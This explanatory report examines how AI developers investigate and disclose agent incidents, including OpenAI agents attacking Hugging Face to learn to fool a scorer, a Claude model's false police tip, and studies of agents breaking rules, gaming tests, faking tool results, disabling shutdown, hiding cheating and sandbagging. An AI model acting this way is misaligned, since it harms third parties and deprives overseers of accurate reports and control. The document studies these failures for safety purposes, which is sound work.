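OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data. They reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

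The reviewers estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks, but the reviewers concluded that the agents could already produce answers. In their view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's shorter post mentions both motives. If the reviewers are right, hiding the answers more carefully would leave much of the problem in place.

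The review had several limits, most of which its authors describe themselves:

- OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards.
- The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or how training had produced the behaviour.
- The reviewers could not question the model that was mainly responsible.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the broad scope and terms of the review.
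- About 7% of the records contained tool results that agents had faked. Those the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The reviewers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. This does not mean that the company influenced their conclusions, and they could hardly have done the work without the credits. They handled the deletions well by stating at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

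The scope of the review was its most serious limitation as evidence about reporting. The reviewers did not investigate why the May warning went no further or whether the decision on 27 June was reasonable, so the public account of both comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings, but the technical report lists it among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues found that breached companies that use this arrangement often end up with no written report, but OpenAI published a 37-page report.

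Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents. The report also contained less of the raw evidence than Hugging Face's own analysis, published four weeks earlier.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is more generous. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour and suggests experiments that remove parts of a model's training data to see what changes. Only the developer has the data and computers for this, so even an independent investigator would need its cooperation.

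### What companies gained and lost by disclosing

OpenAI's disclosure had a clear benefit because it led Anthropic to begin its search, which found victims who did not know that anyone had broken into their systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Like the Heartbleed warnings, OpenAI's account was specific enough to act on. Few companies run tests like these, so the lesson only had to reach a small group.

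Disclosure also brought criticism. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described smaller incidents on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

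The police had a fair complaint, since a false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. But the remedy depends on what caused the two-month delay. A reporting deadline would help if Anthropic knew about the tip for weeks without telling the police, but if it took that long to notice the tip, it would need better monitoring. In its July incidents, Anthropic took no more than four days from starting its search to tell the victims it could reach, but by then the earliest intrusion was about three months old.

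Government investigators also became involved. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that by 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 14 October, the FTC sent each company a demand for documents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises the details, which came from one person familiar with the inquiry. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. If those organisations include outside evaluators such as METR, developers may become more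 careful about what they let evaluators see.

An inquiry like this could discourage disclosure, because a regulator can use a company's candid account to decide which documents to request. A laboratory that had a similar incident and said nothing might attract less attention. But the FTC is looking at possible harm to consumers, and exempting a company from consumer law because it had published a report would be hard to defend. Customers have a right to know if a company advertised safeguards it did not have.

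So far, the inquiry has not visibly stopped either company from reporting incidents. Anthropic published its October report nine days after news of the investigation. This is only weak evidence that investigations don't discourage reporting, because a company that expects a subpoena has little to gain by hiding what it will have to disclose anyway. Any such effect would be clearer at laboratories that nobody is investigating yet, but outsiders can't see the incidents those laboratories decide to keep quiet about.

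### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

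OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused all three of repeated violations, which went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published the details.

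The three employees dispute this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, say they acted within the company's rules as they stood. Each has also given a more specific account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and says he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.
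- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

If Wang's account is complete, her case is close to the standard one for non-punitive reporting. If OpenAI is right that she broke the rules repeatedly, most just culture schemes would allow some discipline. For Korbak, much depends on whether a similar colleague would have done the same (Reason's substitution test). The letter says that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time", while OpenAI calls them clear. The written rules in force at the time and the messages in question would help to settle this, but neither is public.

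OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the evidence, such as the employees' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. It could still give each of these employees a written explanation and tell the remaining staff exactly what they may share with an outside evaluator. The letter asks for such rules. In an internal memo it gave to NPR, OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and stated that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

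### Have sanctions discouraged reporting?

Korbak et al. write that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They know many of these people, so their view deserves some weight, but they are also parties to the dispute. No published survey or count of internal reports compares OpenAI before and after the dismissals.

Neither side claims that OpenAI dismissed anyone for causing the Hugging Face incident or for reporting it internally. The dispute is mostly about what employees are allowed to tell outsiders, so any chilling effect would probably appear first in outside reviews. The next employee who acts as METR's contact may ask a lawyer before answering each question, in which case METR would learn much less from six days of access.

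But staff respond to what they believe happened, which may differ from what did happen. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who does not know which rule the three broke cannot be sure of complying with it, so the safest course is to say less. Airlines' written policies on discipline are meant to prevent this.

Fear also does not explain the summer's most important failure. People at OpenAI noticed the warning signs in May and June, months before the dismissals, and no published account suggests they were afraid to mention them. A promise not to punish anyone would have helped little without a clear rule on whom to tell and when to stop a test.

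It is too late to measure how willing OpenAI's staff were to report problems before the dismissals. But an outside body could start asking employees at several laboratories the same few questions every six months, such as whether they would report their own mistakes and whether they know what they may tell an evaluator. If the answers got worse at one laboratory after a dismissal or a subpoena but stayed the same at the others, that would be much better evidence of how such events affect reporting than anyone has now.

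## Can non-punitive reporting apply to an AI system that acts on purpose?

A developer investigating an incident can ask both its employees and the model what happened. But a promise not to punish honest mistakes may not suit a model, because a model can break a rule it has just read and has no job to lose.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to pay all of this month's supplier invoices by Friday. One invoice, for $40,000 of office chairs, needs a second signature, and the person who could sign is on leave. The payment software has an emergency option, which the finance manual reserves for drugs that are about to run out. The agent reads the manual, notes the rule, uses the emergency option anyway and reports that it has paid every invoice.

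### Component, operator or insider

If the agent is like a faulty component, engineers should measure how often it fails, then repair or replace it. If it is like an operator who made a mistake, they should find out what misled it. If it is like a malicious insider, they should restrict its access and distrust its account of the incident.

Comparing an AI system to a component works well when its behaviour is erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide models' errors into a systematic part and a part that varies between attempts. If the hospital reran the task 100 times, an agent that misused the emergency option three times would look like an unreliable component, while one that misused it 95 times would have a consistent tendency.

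*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could not finish without breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document, but in only 4.7% when the user stated it in the request. These figures rose to 43.6% and 8.5% when the software prompted the agents to keep going and sent them back to work if they stopped early. If the violations were random faults, their rate would not depend so much on where the rule appeared.

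The agents had rarely overlooked the rule the way a tired operator might. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under this pressure, the agent had opened the rule before it first used a work tool. In a smaller sample, it had written the rule down first in 89% of cases. The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason.

The insider comparison fits some other cases. In summer 2026, Anthropic tested models from six developers in simulations. The researchers were looking for models that would act on their own motivations, so the results cannot show how common this behaviour is.

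The payment agent is most like an employee who cuts corners to please the boss. But the defences against it should be closer to those used against insider threats, because it may look for another route when one is blocked. In the sample from *Unfinished-Bench*, the most common violation was using an exception procedure after the normal one had failed.

### Reason's questions, put to the payment agent

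Most of the questions in James Reason's culpability test have some meaning for a model.

| Question | What investigators could check | Usable for a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Did it intend the action? | Whether it had read the rule and chose the emergency option deliberately | Yes, as a description of behaviour |
| Did it intend the harm? | Whether it still misuses the option when this does not help finish the task | Partly |
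| Had it taken an unauthorised substance? | At most, whether an attacker had planted a hidden instruction | Hardly |
| Was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? | The same things as for a person | Yes |
| Would a peer have done the same? | What other models do with the same task | Yes, but the answer is not an excuse |
| Does it have a history of unsafe acts? | Records of the same model version at work elsewhere | Yes, for the version |

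The question about procedures may be the most useful. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, but also said the work would be accepted when all the tests passed. Five of the seven models often cheated, mostly by writing code to satisfy the bad test. No model cheated in the 280 runs where the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave the bad test failing and report the conflict. By Reason's standard, much of the fault lay with the original instructions.

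Two Claude models never cheated, however, even with the original instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. Investigators can therefore run the substitution test instead of imagining what a colleague would have done, but the result depends on which models count as peers, since GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior looks normal compared with Gemini's and negligent compared with Claude's.

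Finding that others would have done the same also has different consequences for a model than for a nurse. It would be unfair to punish one nurse for something most nurses would have done, but fairness is no reason to leave a model unchanged. If every model would misuse the emergency payment, the hospital should improve its procedure and the developers should improve their models.

### Does talk of intent help?

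The question about intended harm is the hardest to apply. The agent in some sense wanted to complete the payment, but that does not mean it wanted to expose the hospital to fraud. Some researchers think investigators should be very wary of words like "wanted".

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers relied on impressive anecdotes until one of them, Herb Terrace, studied the recordings systematically and found that trainers had been prompting the chimp without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in scheming studies that lack control conditions and describe models as "pretending". A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend may waver between them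 without causing concern, but the same wavering can look like self-preservation if one of the instructions is to shut down. They also compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour when playing a gangster does not predict how the actor will behave off stage.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that investigators need to know why a model acted as it did, because the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose a model deletes code that monitors it. If the model was confused, which the post calls a *mistake*, requiring approval for deletions may be enough. If it knew that its developer would object, which the post calls *misalignment*, it may bypass that requirement too.

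The post also lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one case, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so when researchers clarified that the shutdown instruction took priority. These examples support both Summerfield and colleagues' warning and the post's case for investigating.

The two views are easier to reconcile if "intent" means a pattern that investigators can test. In one of the post's examples, a coding model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to fix many old errors before it could submit its work, and in 13% of runs it found a way round them. The researchers predicted that it would do this less often if there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. They then let it choose the scope of a review, and found no sign that it steered the reviewer away from its shortcuts. They attributed the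 behaviour to laziness and saw no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong.

"Laziness" here is a prediction about when the model will take shortcuts, and does not require the model to feel tired. Ezell and colleagues similarly classify agents' errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action without assuming a human-like mind. An incident report on the payment agent could record that it misused the emergency option in 60 of 100 reruns, but in only two when the second signatory was available. The hospital would learn more from that than from a box marked "intentional".

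### How training can teach concealment

Training can make a model less likely to admit violations, much as punishment does with employees, without the model deciding to hide them. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the payment agent breaks the signature rule in 20 of 100 training runs and admits it in ten, and the developer penalises those ten. The agent can avoid the penalty by obeying the rule or by no longer admitting violations. If it also earns points for finishing the task, it scores highest by breaking the rule and not admitting it.

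Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. But penalties can also reduce cheating. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes training in which a detector scored programming solutions for signs of cheating, and the model lost points in proportion to that score. With a weak penalty, cheating still earned more than failing on problems that no honest solution could pass. A successful cheat earned 1 point and lost half of its average detector score of 0.88, which left 0.56, while a failed attempt scored about −0.08. In runs with a penalty 20 times as heavy, the cheating rate was 0.3%. A heavy penalty can therefore make cheating rare, at least the kinds researchers can recognise.

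Teaching a model good values may not stop it from learning to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained models to follow a written set of principles and then rewarded them for cheating on programming tasks. The models still learned to cheat, and AI monitors caught fewer of their cheats than they did for a model that had not been trained on the principles. A developer who counted only detected cheats could wrongly conclude that the training on principles had worked.

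### OpenAI's confessions

A developer can instead reward honesty separately from the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, the developer can ask for a confession. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed and records whether it followed each one, along with any doubts. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never changes the reward for the answer.

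OpenAI's method is more lenient than just culture. Under the same rules, a nurse who earned a bonus by skipping a safety check would keep it and get another for admitting the violation. Just culture also withdraws protection from people who cause harm deliberately, while OpenAI's method protects every confession. That makes sense for a model, because its developer most needs to know about deliberate violations and can still restrict or withdraw the model.

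Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A false confession might also fool its scorer half the time, but in an honest one the model can point to the exact line of code that cheats, which is easy to check. If the scorer accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly has the higher expected reward.

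OpenAI tested this with a scoring model that was bad at counting words. The model being trained had to write sentences of particular lengths, and it learned to put false word counts beside them. The same scorer judged its confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of violations that it hides or misses depends on how often it misbehaves. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. If it broke them in half of cases, it would have failed to confess about 9%.

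OpenAI says most of the violations that confessions missed came from confusion, such as when the model did not realise it had made a mistake. People in non-punitive reporting systems also cannot report mistakes they do not notice. Confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, and OpenAI had tested them only on a small scale.

In the 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour in most tests. The exception was a test of whether models deliberately underperform to avoid a restriction on their use. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not give the reason. Confessions may therefore be better evidence of what a model did than of its motive. They may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a model's written reasoning might reveal.

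The protection could weaken if a developer later used confessions to decide which behaviour to train away, because an honest confession would then still lead to a penalty. Developers could reduce this risk by using confessions first to fix unclear instructions and faulty tests.

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to report their own misconduct as it happens by calling a reporting tool. The training greatly reduced undetected misconduct in simulated tasks. The agents reported less when their instructions presented the forbidden act as routine, much as nurses may not report skipping a check that everyone on the ward skips.

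### How far to trust a model's account

Models without such training often leave out what they did wrong. Ozer and Nti examined 467 runs in which agents cheated. Two AI judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in 97% of the runs, but had clearly explained it to the user in only 30%. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of its 120. In the *Unfinished-Bench* sample, the models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose it least.

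Asking a model what it would do is even less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in Ozer and Nti's 200 written dilemmas, although it cheated in most of the programming tasks. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The models also described themselves as less harmful than AI agents in general.

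A convincing apology is also poor evidence of insight. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify a teenage author. DeepSeek V4 explained its errors the most self-critically, often mentioning stereotypes, but in one set of tests it was the least accurate and most confident of the six.

The hospital should therefore ask the payment agent what it did and check the answer against the payment records. If the agent reports that it misused the emergency option because the deadline seemed more important, the hospital can rerun the task without the deadline and see whether the agent waits for the signature.
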